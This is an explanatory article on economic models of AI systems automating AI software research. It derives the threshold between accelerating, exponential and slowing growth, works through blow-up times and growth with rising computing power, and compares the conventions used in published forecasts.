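# Growth above, at and below the self-acceleration threshold in models of AI improving AI software

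## The feedback equation and its threshold

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do some or all of the research that produces better AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find or the process may run short of something that the machines cannot supply.

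Economists use models to turn this disagreement into a quantitative question. Many of these models cover only software, meaning training methods, model architectures, data and whatever else improves AI without more computing power. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so further improvements come sooner and make the software better still.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Computer chips are the standard example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chip makers kept up the pace by hiring more researchers. In the software loop, the AI systems supply the growing workforce, and whether the loop accelerates depends on whether that workforce grows fast enough to make up for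 the rising difficulty.

### The research equation

Let A, the software level, be the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing power yields. A doubles when the same hardware does twice the work, for instance by running twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Improvements that make each copy more capable also count, once converted into the same unit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, counts a capability gain as one doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. Forethought acknowledges that this conversion is speculative. A therefore measures labour more than intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) suggests "labour explosion" as the accurate name for what such models describe. He regards them as something of a lower bound,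 since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

The growth rate g is the proportional rate at which A rises, (dA/dt)/A. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the doubling time gives g, so software that doubles every year has a g of about 0.69 per year, and software that doubles every three months has a g of about 2.8 per year. This is exact if g stays constant during the doubling and close if g changes slowly.

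The equation that links research to progress comes from a model of economic growth that Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed:

dA/dt = θE^λ A^(1−β)

E is the research effort going in at a given moment, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to read:

g = θE^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. One per cent more research labour raises the speed of progress by λ per cent, so doubling the labour multiplies the speed by 2^λ. Doubling the labour therefore doubles the speed if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because researchers working in parallel duplicate and obstruct one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves. With effort unchanged, each doubling of A divides the growth rate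 by 2^β, which is a reduction of about 29 per cent if β is 0.5.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure these exponents, note that an influential growth model by Paul Romer corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. In that model, improvements never get harder to find, and a research staff of constant size keeps A growing at a constant rate forever. If β were above zero, the growth rate of A would fall year after year with the same staff.

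Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from an institute that studies trends in AI, writes the research effort as

E = cA

where c is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Twice the software level means twice the research labour from the same machines. Putting this into the equation for g gives

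g = θc^λ A^(λ−β) = kA^ε

with k = θc^λ and ε = λ − β. Call ε the excess exponent: it is what remains of the response to effort after the difficulty has taken its share. If A is measured in units of its own starting level, so that A = 1 at the outset, then k is simply the growth rate at the outset. The whole model comes down to two numbers, the starting growth rate and ε.

That step assumes that c stays constant, so nothing from outside the loop adds to the research effort. If c grows, effort rises faster than A, and growth can stay exponential even with ε below zero. The step also assumes that research needs only labour. AI research needs experiments too, which require their own computing power, and Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth if better software does little to reduce that requirement. Forethought accounts for experiments by reducing λ. It starts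 with a response of 0.6, which allows for crowding among researchers, and multiplies it by 0.5, the share of software progress it attributes to labour rather than experiments, to get a net response of 0.3. The equation keeps its form as long as λ is this net response.

### Three regimes

Doubling A doubles the research labour in the loop, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The net effect is to multiply the growth rate by 2^ε, so each doubling speeds up growth if λ exceeds β and slows it down if β exceeds λ.

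The time that successive doublings take shows this most plainly, since each one lasts 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Take three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months:

- With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, ε is 0.5. The first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months.
- With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, ε is 0. Every doubling takes 12 months.
- With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, ε is −0.5. The first five doublings take 12, 17, 24, 34 and 48 months.

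Researchers usually describe the same threshold with a ratio, the returns to research:

r = λ/β

The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is easiest to see in a field where people still do the research, and effort E and software A both grow at steady exponential rates. For software's growth rate g = θE^λ A^(−β) to stay constant, rising effort must exactly offset rising difficulty, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If effort doubles every two years and r is 1.5, software doubles one and a half times in those two years, or once every 16 months.

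Under full automation, research labour grows exactly as fast as software. Each doubling of effort produces r doublings of software, and each doubling of software produces one doubling of effort. When r is above 1, a doubling of effort therefore leads to more than one further doubling of effort. Since ε = λ(1 − 1/r), ε is positive when r is above 1, zero when r equals 1 and negative when r is below 1.

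With fixed inputs the regimes are these:

| Position | r | ε | Growth rate g as A rises | Successive doublings | Path of A over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | above 1 | positive | rises | each shorter than the last | hyperbolic |
| At the threshold | 1 | 0 | stays constant | all equal | exponential |
| Below the threshold | below 1 | negative | falls | each longer than the last | polynomial, slower than any exponential |

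Hyperbolic growth differs in kind from fast exponential growth because its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The solution therefore becomes infinite at a definite date, the blow-up time t*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen to real software. The usual interpretation is that the equation may describe a long period of progress well but must fail before t*.

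In the bottom row, growth slows in percentage terms but never stops. With ε = −0.5, A grows roughly as the square of time, so the amount added each year keeps increasing while the percentage added each year declines. Epoch AI calls the two sides of the threshold "foom" and "fizzle", terms it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and "fizzle" can mislead because it sounds like a process that stops. In this literature, "acceleration" normally refers to the percentage. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as growth whose rate g is higher when A is higher, with all outside inputs held fixed. Only the top row meets that definition.

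### Putting a published model into this form

The letter r has different meanings in different sources. Epoch AI, Forethought, and Erdil and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. Ord uses it for the exponent on A once AI labour is included in the equation, so that dA/dt = kA^r and his r equals 1 + λ − β. Cunningham and colleagues work with the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, which is the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by one per cent, counting every route by which A affects that speed. In the fully automated model, that elasticity is also 1 + λ − β.

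| Source | Quantity | In terms of λ and β | Value when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 | To obtain ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI; Forethought; Erdil and colleagues | r, returns to research | λ/β | 2 | λ(1 − 1/r) |
| Ord | r, exponent on A | 1 + λ − β | 1.5 | r − 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity | 1 + λ − β | 1.5 | elasticity − 1 |

All of these quantities cross the threshold at 1, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. Away from 1, confusing them still gives the right regime but can give a badly wrong pace. Suppose a forecaster reads that r is 1.5 in a study that uses the ratio, and that λ is 0.3. The excess exponent ε is then 0.3 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 0.1, and each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent. If the forecaster mistakes 1.5 for Ord's exponent, ε comes out as 0.5 and the growth rate appears to rise by 41 per cent with each doubling.

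Forethought's notation is also easy to misread. Its λ of 0.6 allows only for crowding, while its p of 0.3 is the net response. Its central r of 1.2 corresponds to p and a β of 0.25, so ε is 0.05 and Ord's r would be 1.05. Using λ instead of p with that 1.2 would double ε to 0.1.

The total elasticity in Cunningham and colleagues' paper differs from the partial elasticity, which holds research effort fixed and equals 1 − β, or 0.5 in the table's example. The partial elasticity is below 1 whenever improvements get harder to find, even when the full loop is well above the threshold. The paper also rewrites its condition as a requirement that the product of three factors exceed 1. The first factor, the "return to R&D", is λ/β. The other two measure how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities and how strongly capabilities respond to software efficiency. Writing E = cA assumes that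 the product of these two is exactly 1. If it is some other number m, effort rises as A^m, and mλ replaces λ throughout. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and m = 0.5, mλ and β are both 0.5, so the loop is exactly at the threshold even though λ/β is 2.

Converting other models requires only renaming variables and checking which parameter values belong together. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the wider economy, uses φ_S for the difficulty of software research and λ_S for the response to spending on it. Its default φ_S of 0.32 comes from dividing a λ_S of 0.4 by returns of 1.25, which is r in Epoch AI's convention. For the next parameter in its list, however, GATE uses a λ_S of 0.14, and dividing that by 0.32 would give an r of 0.44, below the threshold. For a model in an unfamiliar form, one can find ε directly by raising A by one per cent, holding everything outside the loop fixed,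 and calculating the percentage change in g. In many models ε changes as A rises, so the result holds only for the level of A tested.

### What r does not determine

The returns to research, r, determine only whether a loop is above, at or below the threshold. Two loops with an r of 2 can accelerate at very different rates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, ε is 0.5, and the growth rate doubles each time the software improves fourfold, or doubles twice. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, ε is 0.1, and the growth rate doubles only after ten doublings of the software, an improvement of about a thousandfold. Forethought's illustration lies between the two. Its r of 2.5 and net λ of 0.3 give an ε of 0.18, so the software doubles between five and six times for each doubling of its growth rate.

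The starting growth rate, k, changes how quickly software improves but not the shape of the growth curve. Because k multiplies the whole right-hand side of g = kA^ε, a loop that starts twice as fast reaches every level of A in half the time. The value of k can be as uncertain as any other in the model. Forethought assumes that software, in its units, had recently been doubling every three months, and that full automation would immediately make progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with 8 as the central value. The first doubling after automation then takes about 11 days in the central case, but could take as little as three days or as long as six weeks. The time from automation to any given level of software varies by the same factor of sixteen, whatever the value of r.

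## Calculating growth above the threshold

With fixed inputs and a positive ε, the equation g = kA^ε has an exact solution determined by the starting software level A₀, the starting growth rate g₀ and ε. The shortest derivation solves for the growth rate first, then the software level.

### Solving the equation

Since g varies as A^ε, a one per cent rise in A raises g by ε per cent. A rises at the proportional rate g, so g itself rises at the proportional rate εg:

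(dg/dt)/g = εg, or dg/dt = εg²

Now consider the reciprocal, 1/g, which is long when progress is slow and short when progress is fast. Its rate of change is −(dg/dt)/g², and putting εg² in place of dg/dt leaves just −ε. So 1/g falls by the same amount in every unit of time:

1/g(t) = 1/g₀ − εt

Inverting both sides gives the growth rate:

g(t) = g₀/(1 − εg₀t)

The ratio g/g₀ equals (A/A₀)^ε, so raising it to the power 1/ε gives the software level:

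A(t) = A₀(1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε)

Both expressions become infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

t* = 1/(εg₀)

The blow-up has a definite date because 1/g falls in a straight line and so must reach zero. In exponential growth, 1/g is constant, so there is no blow-up.

Suppose software starts with a growth rate of 0.05 per month and ε is 0.5. Then 1/g starts at 20 months and falls by half a month every month, so t* is 40 months. After 20 months the growth rate has doubled to 0.1 per month and the software is 4 times better than at the start. After 36 months the growth rate is 0.5 per month and the software is 100 times better. After 39 months the growth rate is 2 per month and the software is 1,600 times better.

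The formula for g(t) implies that, for every positive ε, the growth rate has doubled when half the time to t* has passed, risen tenfold when 90 per cent has passed and risen a hundredfold when 99 per cent has passed. The value of ε determines how much the software has improved at each of these points. The time remaining is always 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate, so a forecaster can restart the calculation at any moment.

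### Adding up the doubling times

The same date follows from adding the lengths of successive doublings, which requires no calculus once the first doubling time is known. Setting A = MA₀ in the solution gives the time that software takes to improve by a factor of M:

t = (1 − M^(−ε))/(εg₀)

With M = 2, this is the length of the first doubling, d₁ = (1 − 2^(−ε))/(εg₀). Each later doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Writing q for 2^(−ε), the total is

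d₁(1 + q + q² + q³ + ...) = d₁/(1 − q)

This sum is finite when q is below 1, that is, when ε is positive. Substituting the expression for d₁ cancels the factor 1 − 2^(−ε) and leaves 1/(εg₀), as before. In the example above, the first doubling takes 11.7 months and q is 0.707, so the total is 11.7/0.293, or 40 months.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the doubling series. Their toy model starts with a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of hardware. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. The next doubling requires three papers because the easier ideas have already been found, but two researchers write them in 1.5 months. Each later doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the one before but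 has twice as many researchers to write them, so it takes 75 per cent as long.

The total is 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8 months, which is where Eth and Davidson place the asymptote. In the equation, λ is 1 because twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. The difficulty rises by half with each doubling, so 2^β is 1.5 and β is 0.585. That makes ε about 0.415 and r about 1.7. The toy workforce grows in jumps rather than smoothly as in the equation, but a smooth curve with the same ε and the same first doubling completes every later doubling on the same date.

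Most of the improvement comes at the end. In this example, software is 32 times better after 6.1 months, about 1,000 times better after 7.5 months, and about a million times better with less than a day of the eight months left.

### How crowding changes the date

Eth and Davidson also work through an example in which r is 3 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month, again with fixed hardware. Each later doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, so the next four last about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Their figures stop there, but summing the infinite series gives a blow-up time of 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 months, or about 81 days.

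The 63 per cent depends on λ as well as r. Eth and Davidson leave out crowding, which means setting λ to 1. An r of 3 then implies a β of one third and an ε of two thirds, and 2^(−2/3) is 0.63. Crowding lowers λ, and since ε = λ(1 − 1/r), ε falls in proportion even if r is still 3. The table repeats the calculation with Forethought's two lower values of λ, which are 0.6 for crowding alone and 0.3 for the net response.

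| λ | ε | Each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Blow-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 63% | 80 days | 81 days |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 76% | 116 days | 124 days |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 87% | 174 days | 232 days |

All three rows start with a doubling time of 30 days, but a smaller λ would probably lengthen this first doubling too. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and they guess that automation would cut this to a month or two. Cutting it to one month requires a sixfold increase in speed, which takes 6 times as much research labour if λ is 1, 20 times as much if λ is 0.6 and about 390 times as much if λ is 0.3. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to supply orders of magnitude more labour than human researchers do, so a one-month start is possible even in the last row.

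*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so ε is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the blow-up time is 19 months. More usefully, Chan and colleagues report that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. This agrees with the rule for the growth rate, which puts the tenfold rise at nine-tenths of the blow-up time, or about 17 months.

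Their date depends heavily on the high λ. With the same r and the same first doubling, lowering λ to 1 moves the blow-up from 19 months to 26, and lowering it to 0.3 moves the blow-up to 80 months. Two forecasters who agree about the returns to research could therefore differ by five years about the date.

### Solomonoff's calculation

AI researchers considered blow-up times long before these models existed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement. He was writing about computer hardware, where the cost of a given amount of computing had been halving about every four years.

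Ord retells the idea as a series. Suppose that the researchers making computers faster are AIs that run on those computers. When computing speed doubles, the researchers work twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and the total for infinitely many doublings is 2/(1 − 0.5), or four years. Halving the time at each step means that ε is 1. The series assumes that twice the labour gives twice the speed of progress (λ = 1) and that improvements never get harder to find (β = 0). Ord points out that chip progress has required more and more labour and capital, which would make the real ε smaller.

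The original calculation is less tidy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let people go on working alongside the machines and let the machines multiply through steady spending, so his result assumes growing inputs. He expected that once AI systems had matched the whole community of computer scientists, the combined workforce would be twice as large and computing costs would halve every two years instead of every four. Let c be the size of the combined workforce, measured in units of the human one, and let R be annual spending. An R of 1 would buy, in one year at the starting prices, as much AI labour as the entire human community supplies. His two assumptions, that spending adds machines at the current price and that the price falls at a rate proportional to c, combine into

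dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

For large c the squared term dominates, and the equation behaves like the hyperbolic one with ε equal to 1. Solomonoff gave the time to infinity as 4.62 years when R is 1, 11.11 years when R is 0.1 and 21.51 years when R is 0.01. Integrating the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the spending to a hundredth makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because the blow-up depends mostly on falling prices.

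In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff argued that even this was too cautious in one respect. He reasoned that two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, but parts of one large machine can share everything in full detail, so a machine with n times the capacity should be much more than n times as productive. His argument implies a λ above 1, as Chan and colleagues estimate, but he offered no measurement to support it. The case for a λ below 1 rests on duplication and poor coordination among human researchers, and it is unclear how far AI researchers would share those problems.

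### What the blow-up time means

Solomonoff held that his equations must fail before the blow-up time, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down near the infinite point. He thought their weakest assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He still considered a hundredfold growth of the research workforce very likely within the 11 years that his middle case allowed.

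That judgement shows how much can depend on the last stretch of a hyperbola. In his equation, with R at 0.1, the workforce reaches ten times its starting size only about 14 months before it becomes infinite, and a hundred times only about six weeks before. His hundredfold growth would arrive on time only if the equation stayed accurate for 99 per cent of the time leading up to that point.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola with ε equal to 1 to two thousand years of world population figures. Their curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted a month before that date that the world population was still finite. The curve fitted the past data, but that fit did not show when population growth would stop following it.

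In defence of such models, Ord notes that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but across many orders of magnitude of A, and that it would be a successful model if it predicted that range better than equally simple alternatives. In the toy model of AI researchers writing papers, the equation would fail about two weeks before its eight-month date if software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching a ceiling, and within the final day if it could improve a millionfold. Raising the ceiling by a factor of a thousand delays the end of the process by only about two weeks, so a forecaster who badly misjudges the ceiling can still predict fairly accurately when software will reach it.

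This defence rests on the strong assumption that the equation holds until the ceiling is close. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to reduce growth rates far before the singularity, making the path S-shaped, and they consider it unknown at what point this would start for AI research. Growth can also be limited by how long each improvement takes, even when there is still room to improve. In the r = 3 example with λ = 1, the tenth doubling would take about 11 hours, but Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can currently last three months or more. A process that depends on such runs could not double that quickly, and delays of this kind can remove the blow-up altogether.

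What an infinite value implies also depends on the quantity being measured. Ord gives the example of a system whose reliability improves until it makes no mistakes. Its average time between failures becomes infinite when it reaches 100 per cent accuracy, which is not impossible. Infinite software efficiency, A, would instead mean unlimited work from a fixed set of chips. Ord adds that even this would not necessarily make a system better than people at everything, since some tasks are hard to train for because there is no clear way to score an answer.

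Another reason not to treat t* as an exact date is that the equation assumes smooth progress, whereas real improvements arrive one at a time and at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues instead model improvements as random arrivals whose rate rises with A, still with fixed inputs. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the model gives a spread of possible dates instead of a single one. If every improvement doubles the software, the case with an ε of 0.39 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months on average has a mean blow-up time of 19 months, as in the series. There is a 5 per cent chance that the blow-up comes before about 10 months and a 5 per cent chance that it comes after about 32. These figures assume that all the parameters are known exactly. The spread narrows if progress comes in many small steps, but the step size is an assumption that nobody has measured.

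### Common mistakes

The best-known error is to read t* as a forecast of infinite improvement. A simple precaution is to quote the time to a finite improvement by a factor of M instead, which is t = t*(1 − M^(−ε)). The two times are close when ε is large. In the crowding table, software with a λ of 1 becomes a thousand times better one day before t*. With a λ of 0.3 it does so 58 days before t*, so quoting t* would overstate the wait by a third. The gap widens as r approaches 1.

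A quieter error concerns the starting doubling time, which can mean different things above the threshold. The growth rate rises during the first doubling, so that doubling finishes sooner than the starting pace would suggest. The doubling time at the starting pace is 0.69/g₀. The actual first doubling time is (1 − 2^(−ε))/(εg₀), which is shorter. And 1/g₀, which appears in the formula for t*, is not a doubling time at all, but the time in which software would grow by a factor of 2.72 if the starting pace continued. Li and colleagues show what happens when someone puts the same 4.5 months into each of these places with ε at 0.39:

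| What the 4.5 months stands for | Starting growth rate g₀, per month | Actual first doubling | Blow-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual first doubling time | 0.135 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months |
| The doubling time at the starting pace, 0.69/g₀ | 0.154 | 3.9 months | 16.7 months |
| 1/g₀ | 0.222 | 2.7 months | 11.5 months |

The first two readings converge as ε shrinks, because the growth rate then changes little during a single doubling. The third is wrong for any ε. The same choice affects Solomonoff's idea. If "doubling every two years" describes the initial growth rate, the blow-up comes after 2.9 years. If it describes how long the first doubling actually takes, the blow-up comes after four years.

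Using a value of r from one convention in another distorts a predicted date even more. A reader who mistakes the r of 3 in Eth and Davidson's example for Ord's exponent on A would set ε to 2 instead of two thirds. Each doubling would then take a quarter as long as the last, and the blow-up would come after 40 days instead of 81. If the true λ were 0.3, the correct figure would be 232 days.

Some papers do not use r, and others define it differently. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ for 1 − β. When research labour and experiments each contribute a constant percentage to progress, they find hyperbolic growth if φ + (1 − γ)λ exceeds 1, where γ is the weight on experiments. This sum equals 1 + ε, so subtracting 1 gives the ε needed for the blow-up formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has separate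 returns for making AI systems cheaper to run and for making them more capable, and the smaller of the two determines whether software diverges in finite time. In that paper, r − 1 is the percentage rise in the growth rate for each 1% increase in cumulative research, after allowing for duplication. The exponent ε is the percentage rise for each 1% increase in software, and it equals β(r − 1). If r is 3 and β is one third, ε is two thirds, which again gives 81 days.

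## Calculating growth below the threshold

When returns to research are below one, software keeps improving, and its long-run growth rate depends on inputs from outside the loop. If computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed, the growth rate falls towards zero and the software level A grows as a power of time. If those inputs keep growing exponentially, the growth rate settles at a fixed positive value. The common claim that growth below the threshold slows to a steady exponential rate is therefore true only when outside inputs grow.

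### Growth with fixed inputs

The method that gave the hyperbolic solution also works when ε is negative. The growth rate still obeys dg/dt = εg², so 1/g still changes by −ε in every unit of time. Now −ε is positive, and 1/g rises in a straight line instead of falling to zero. With |ε| standing for β − λ, the size of the shortfall,

1/g(t) = 1/g₀ + |ε|t

g(t) = g₀/(1 + |ε|g₀t)

A(t) = A₀(1 + |ε|g₀t)^(1/|ε|)

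After a while the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters, and A grows roughly in proportion to t^(1/|ε|). If |ε| is 1, A grows linearly, and if |ε| is 2, it grows as the square root of time.

One version of Eth and Davidson's toy model of AI researchers writing papers, from their Forethought article, behaves this way. The first doubling is unchanged, but each later one requires three times as many papers as the one before, with only twice as many researchers to write them. The first three doublings therefore take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, with each taking 50% longer than the last. In the equation, λ is 1 and 2^β is 3, so β is 1.585, |ε| is 0.585 and r is 0.63. The smooth curve A = (1 + t/4)^1.71, with t in months, passes through the same doublings. On this curve, software is 11 times better after one year, 28 times better after two and 80 times better after four.

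The growth rate first halves after 1/(|ε|g₀), which is four months in this example. The next halving takes eight months, and the one after that takes sixteen. Most of the drop in the growth rate therefore comes early, followed by a long, slow decline.

### Eth and Davidson's example with r = 0.7

Growth below the threshold slows over time, but it can still be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7, hardware is fixed and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With λ at 1 again, β is 1.43 and ε is −0.43. Each doubling then takes 2^0.43 times as long as the one before, or about 35 per cent longer. The first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes 32 times better in 300 days. Eth and Davidson round this to about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

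Software efficiency improves 46-fold in the first year, then by a factor of 4.0 in the second, 2.4 in the third and 1.9 in the fourth. Eth and Davidson estimate that it doubled every six months under human researchers. If so, growth slows to that rate after about 17 months.

They compare the first year with the pace at which the capacity of the most advanced AI systems was improving when they wrote, counting better hardware, higher spending and better software. They consider the two perhaps similar, but call the comparison incredibly rough. This matters for proposals to pause AI development, because a developer that stopped adding hardware on the day AI systems took over the research could still see about a year of progress at the earlier overall pace, made by systems already able to do AI research unaided.

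The result is sensitive to λ, in the opposite direction from above the threshold. Crowding moves ε closer to zero for any given r, which makes the slowdown here gentler. If r is still 0.7 and the first doubling still takes a month, lowering λ to 0.3 makes each doubling take only 9 per cent longer than the last, and software improves about 340-fold in the first year instead of 46-fold. In practice, a lower λ would probably also make the first doubling slower, offsetting some or all of this gain.

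### Slower than exponential, but not stagnant

Growth theorists have also studied power-law growth. Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, argued that economists had been too quick to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation. They quoted Alwyn Young (1998), who wrote that without large enough spillovers from old ideas to new ones "the development of the economy grinds to a halt". Young was discussing Jones's model with a constant population, a case that Groth and colleagues believed nobody had yet worked through.

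Groth and colleagues proposed calling growth "regular" when the growth rate's percentage rate of decline is proportional to the growth rate itself. The constant of proportionality is the damping coefficient, which they write as β and which equals |ε| in the notation used here. A coefficient of zero gives exponential growth, and an infinite coefficient gives complete stagnation. At every value in between, the quantity grows without limit even though its growth rate tends to zero.

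When r is below one, AI labour speeds up growth by lowering the damping coefficient. With a fixed staff of human researchers, nothing offsets the rising difficulty, so the coefficient is β, or 1.43 in the r = 0.7 example. Software then grows as t^0.7, with smaller additions every year. When AI systems do the research, the coefficient drops to β − λ, or 0.43, and software grows as t^2.33, with larger additions every year. Neither path is exponential, but the difference between them is large over a decade.

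Groth and colleagues found that the power law depends on continued investment in research. In Jones's model with a constant population, a planner who discounts the future at a constant rate eventually moves every worker out of research, and growth stops. Growth continues if the planner weighs all generations equally, or in a second model where knowledge is a by-product of ordinary production and requires no extra resources. The corresponding assumption for software is that AI research keeps a constant share of a fixed stock of chips. If a developer moved chips to other uses as returns declined, progress would slow faster than the formula predicts.

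Groth and colleagues also applied the formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War and described the fit as remarkable. Britain had a damping coefficient of 0.17 and a growth rate of 2.3 per cent in 1951, while Germany had a coefficient of 1.43 and a growth rate of 12.4 per cent. From these values, the formula gives growth after fifty years of 1.9 per cent for Britain and 1.3 per cent for Germany. They did not claim that the power law described the data better than a gradual approach to steady exponential growth would. Decades of falling growth rates can fit either pattern, even though only the power law has growth falling towards zero.

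### The growth-rate equation with growing inputs

Suppose now that the computing power available for AI research, c, grows at a constant proportional rate n. The research equation is still g = θc^λ A^ε. A one per cent rise in c raises g by λ per cent, and a one per cent rise in A changes g by ε per cent. Since c grows at rate n and A grows at rate g,

(dg/dt)/g = λn + εg

This equation covers all three regimes. The first term is the push from outside the loop, which is always positive when inputs grow. The second is the loop's own effect, and below the threshold it is negative and gets stronger as g rises. The two terms cancel when

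g* = λn/(β − λ)

Dividing the top and bottom by β gives a simpler form:

g* = nr/(1 − r)

The same result follows from counting doublings. One doubling of computing power doubles the research effort, which yields r doublings of software. Those add r further doublings of effort, which yield r² more doublings of software, and so on. The total is r + r² + r³ + ..., which equals r/(1 − r) when r is below 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling of computing power eventually leads to 2.33 doublings of software, 0.7 directly and 1.63 through the feedback loop.

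Below the threshold, the growth-rate equation can also be written as

dg/dt = λng(1 − g/g*)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that approaches the largest number its environment can support. If g starts below g*, it rises towards it. If g starts above, perhaps because automation has just given research a large boost, it falls towards it. The exact solution is again simplest for the reciprocal:

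1/g(t) = 1/g* + (1/g₀ − 1/g*)e^(−λnt)

The doubling time at the current pace is 0.69/g, so it follows the same curve. Its distance from its final value halves with every 1/λ doublings of computing power. If computing power doubles every seven months, the distance halves every seven months when λ is 1 and every 23 months when λ is 0.3. The response to effort, λ, therefore determines how quickly growth settles to the final rate set by r and n.

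The starting growth rate doesn't affect g*, but it permanently affects the level of software. In the r = 0.7 example, a loop that starts out growing twice as fast as another eventually grows at the same rate, but its software is then about five times better at any given date.

### Adding computing power to the r = 0.7 example

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. This makes n equal to ln 3.3, or 1.19 per year. With r at 0.7, g* is 2.33 × 1.19, or 2.79 per year, so software improves 16-fold a year. It doubles every three months, the same pace that Forethought assumed for software shortly before automation.

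The table compares this with fixed computing power. In both columns, λ is 1 and the growth rate starts at 0.81 per month, Eth and Davidson's initial pace.

| Year after full automation | Software improvement in that year, fixed computing power | Software improvement in that year, computing power growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46-fold | 168-fold |
| 2 | 4.0-fold | 24-fold |
| 3 | 2.4-fold | 18-fold |
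| 4 | 1.9-fold | 17-fold |
| Long run | growth rate tends to zero | 16-fold |

The columns measure only software. Total AI research labour grows faster, at n + g*, because the number of chips is also rising. In the long run, this labour increases more than fiftyfold a year.

Growth approaches g* from above in this example, but it could also approach from below. Suppose automation gave no initial boost and software was still doubling every six months when AI systems took over. With the same r, λ and n, the doubling time at the current pace would fall to 3.9 months after one year and 3.3 months after two, and would eventually approach 3.0 months. Progress would accelerate for years even though the loop was always below the threshold. This is why Cunningham and colleagues hold outside inputs fixed when they define a self-sustaining acceleration.

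The 16-fold figure depends heavily on n, and the growth of the world's total stock of chips may not be the right measure. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that pace, software would improve 8.5-fold a year in the long run. A single developer may add computing power faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, a rate at which software would improve 25-fold a year. The equation uses only the computing power that goes to AI research, which could grow faster or more slowly than any of these totals.

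The simple formula may also understate the effect of extra chips, because it assumes they would only run more AI researchers, when they would also run more experiments. Forethought's net λ of 0.3 covers only labour and omits an equal response to experiments. If computing power for both grows at rate n, and better software does not reduce the computing power each experiment needs, the contribution from extra chips is 0.6n instead of 0.3n, while the response to better software stays at 0.3. This doubles g*, so with r at 0.7, software would improve about 260-fold a year instead of 16-fold.

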